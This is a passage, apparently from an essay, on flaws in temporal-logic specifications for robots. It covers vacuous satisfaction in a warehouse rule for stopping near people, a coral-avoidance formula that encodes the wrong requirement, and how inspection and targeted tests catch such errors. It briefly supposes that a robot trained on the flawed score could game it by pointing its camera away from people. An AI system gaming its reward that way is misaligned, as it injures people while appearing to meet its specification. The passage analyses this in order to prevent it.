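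One safeguard would be to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it. Siu and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on this alone, because their participants did no better with the English versions. Those versions followed the formulas line by line, so a freer explanation with examples might work better.

### A formula that holds while the robot does harm

Suppose engineers want a warehouse robot to stop for people, and write

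always (if the robot detects a person, its speed is below 0.1 metres per second).

In logic, "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it holds whenever A is false. If the robot never detects anyone, it satisfies the formula at any speed. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

The robustness score makes the problem worse. Suppose the detector gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and the robot counts as detecting a person when the confidence is above 0.5. The margin for "not detected" is then 0.5 minus the confidence, and the margin for speed is 0.1 minus the speed. The score for "or" is the larger of the two margins. The table shows the critical moment of each of three runs, which is also that run's lowest-scoring moment.

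| Run | Detector confidence | Speed (m/s) | Margin for "not detected" | Margin for speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a person and stops | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sees a person and drives on | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Looks the wrong way and hits someone | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.45 | −1.4 | 0.45 |

The run that injures someone has the highest score. A method that ranks demonstrations by this formula would treat that run as the best example, and a robot trained on the score could score higher by pointing its camera away from people. Model checking wouldn't help, because the policy satisfies the formula.

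Vacuous satisfaction is often harmless. For example, a robot that never gets wet vacuously satisfies "dry off before recharging". It becomes dangerous when the condition can be false while the hazard is present. That can happen here because the formula applies only when a person is detected, and the robot can fail to detect someone who is there.

A better formula reverses the condition:

always (if the robot's speed is 0.1 metres per second or more, it has seen that the path ahead is clear).

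A robot that can't see must now stop. A robot can satisfy this formula vacuously too, but only by staying below 0.1 metres per second, which is far less dangerous. Engineers still have to make sure that "clear" means the sensors have covered the path, not just that they found nothing.

A formula can also correctly express the wrong requirement. Watanabe and colleagues illustrate their logic with an underwater robot that should steer clear of coral reefs to avoid damaging them. Their example formula requires that whenever the robot is at a reef, it is away from it one step later. A robot could enter the reef on every second step without violating this formula, which expresses "always escape from coral within one step" when the mission required "never enter coral".

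### What inspection and testing can catch

The best argument for written specifications is that people can find errors in them by reading, as with the flaws in the cocktail rule and the learned "until" formula. A reward stored in a neural network could contain the same flaws, and nobody could find them by reading its weights. Siu and colleagues found that untrained readers and confident experts often miss errors in specifications, which weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it. Review by eye shouldn't be the only check.

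Programs can do much of the checking. Engineers can run the formula on recordings of past accidents, and if an accident gets a positive score, the formula is wrong. They can also count how many test runs make each condition true. If a robot completes 500 runs without detecting a person, those runs don't test whether it stops for people, and the engineers should stage some runs with a person, or a dummy, in the way.

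Random testing is much weaker. In one set of tests, Roy and Huang let their program stop after comparing only a few candidates, and it returned 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments. They then compared how each formula and the teacher classified random runs. Sixty runs per formula exposed 3 of the 135, and 300 runs exposed 21. The rest misclassified at most 0.2% of random runs. But a trained robot doesn't act at random. If the runs that a formula wrongly accepts are quicker or earn more reward, training will make them common.

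Targeted tests avoid this problem. Given the formula and a plausible alternative, such as the same formula with an "always" added, a program can construct a run that satisfies one and violates the other. For the rule about stopping for people, that might be a run in which nobody is near at the start and someone walks up a minute later. The engineer then only has to say whether the robot may keep driving, which is easier than judging whether every run that satisfies a formula is safe. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people example runs alongside specifications. Roy and Huang have not yet tested their questions on human users.
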